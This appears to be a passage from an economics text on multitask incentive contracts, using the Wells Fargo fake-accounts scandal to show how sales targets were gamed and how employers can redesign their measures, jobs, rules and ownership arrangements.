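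Branch employees at the bank Wells Fargo had to meet demanding targets for the number of accounts and other products they sold, and those who missed them could lose their jobs. In September 2016, American regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined the bank 185 million dollars because employees had opened accounts and credit cards without customers' permission. The bank first identified about 2 million accounts that might be unauthorised and later raised the figure to about 3.5 million. It had dismissed about 5,300 employees for such practices over five years.

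In terms of the two-task model, the bank measured sales closely but did not properly measure whether customers wanted what they got. Each false account raised the number of accounts, so that number could not reveal the problem. Customers rarely put money into an account they did not ask for, so managers could have detected the problem by checking how many new accounts stayed empty or closed within a few months. They could also have telephoned a random sample of new account holders. If the number of accounts per customer rises while deposits and card spending per customer do not, the bank should suspect that its employees are opening accounts that bring in no new business. Repeated dismissals for the same offence should also have led it to question the targets.

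### Alternatives to a higher premium

An employer can often improve work more by changing what she measures than by paying more. Wells Fargo could have counted only the accounts that customers were still using six months later. Such a measure usually depends more on luck, but it may still be worth using. In the two-task example, paying for sales alone produces a joint gain of at most 10. If the owner could instead measure the combined value of sales and service, but with a standard deviation of 100 rather than 50, the best premium would be 0.5 and the joint gain would rise to 25.

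She can also divide the work differently. Holmström and Milgrom find that an employer should put tasks that are easy to measure into one job and tasks that are hard to measure into another, even if the two workers are equally good at everything. She should offer stronger incentives in the first job. If the salesperson only sells and a colleague on a flat wage looks after existing customers, his premium can go back up to 0.8 without harming service. This won't work if customers need the same person for sales and service.

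Rules can take the place of incentives, because the owner can get more service from the salesperson either by paying him for it or by taking away more attractive uses of his time. Holmström and Milgrom therefore expect employers to restrict private business during working hours most strictly where they cannot measure the work well. Someone on commission already has a reason to concentrate on selling, so the employer can leave him more freedom than an office worker on a fixed salary. Holmström and Milgrom cite evidence from the electronics industry, where companies tend to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent agents when some aspects of performance are hard to measure. An employer can forbid her own staff to sell other companies' products, while an independent agent may neglect hers for products that pay him a higher commission.

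Ownership also affects how well a worker looks after equipment. A driver who earns a high rate per delivery has little reason to take care of the company's van. If he owns the van, he bears the cost of wearing it out, so the company can pay him a high rate without encouraging him to neglect it. But he also bears the risk of breakdowns and of a fall in the van's value. Holmström and Milgrom therefore expect workers to own their equipment when they are not very risk-averse and the equipment's value is fairly predictable.

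Finally, the employer can pay a fixed wage and rely on supervision, a minimum standard or the worker's own interest in the job. Wells Fargo abolished product sales targets for its branch employees in 2016. Lazear and Shaw cite Richard Freeman and Morris Kleiner's study of a shoe manufacturer that replaced piece rates with time-based pay. Productivity fell, but profits rose, because piece rates had worked against other goals, such as keeping inventories low.
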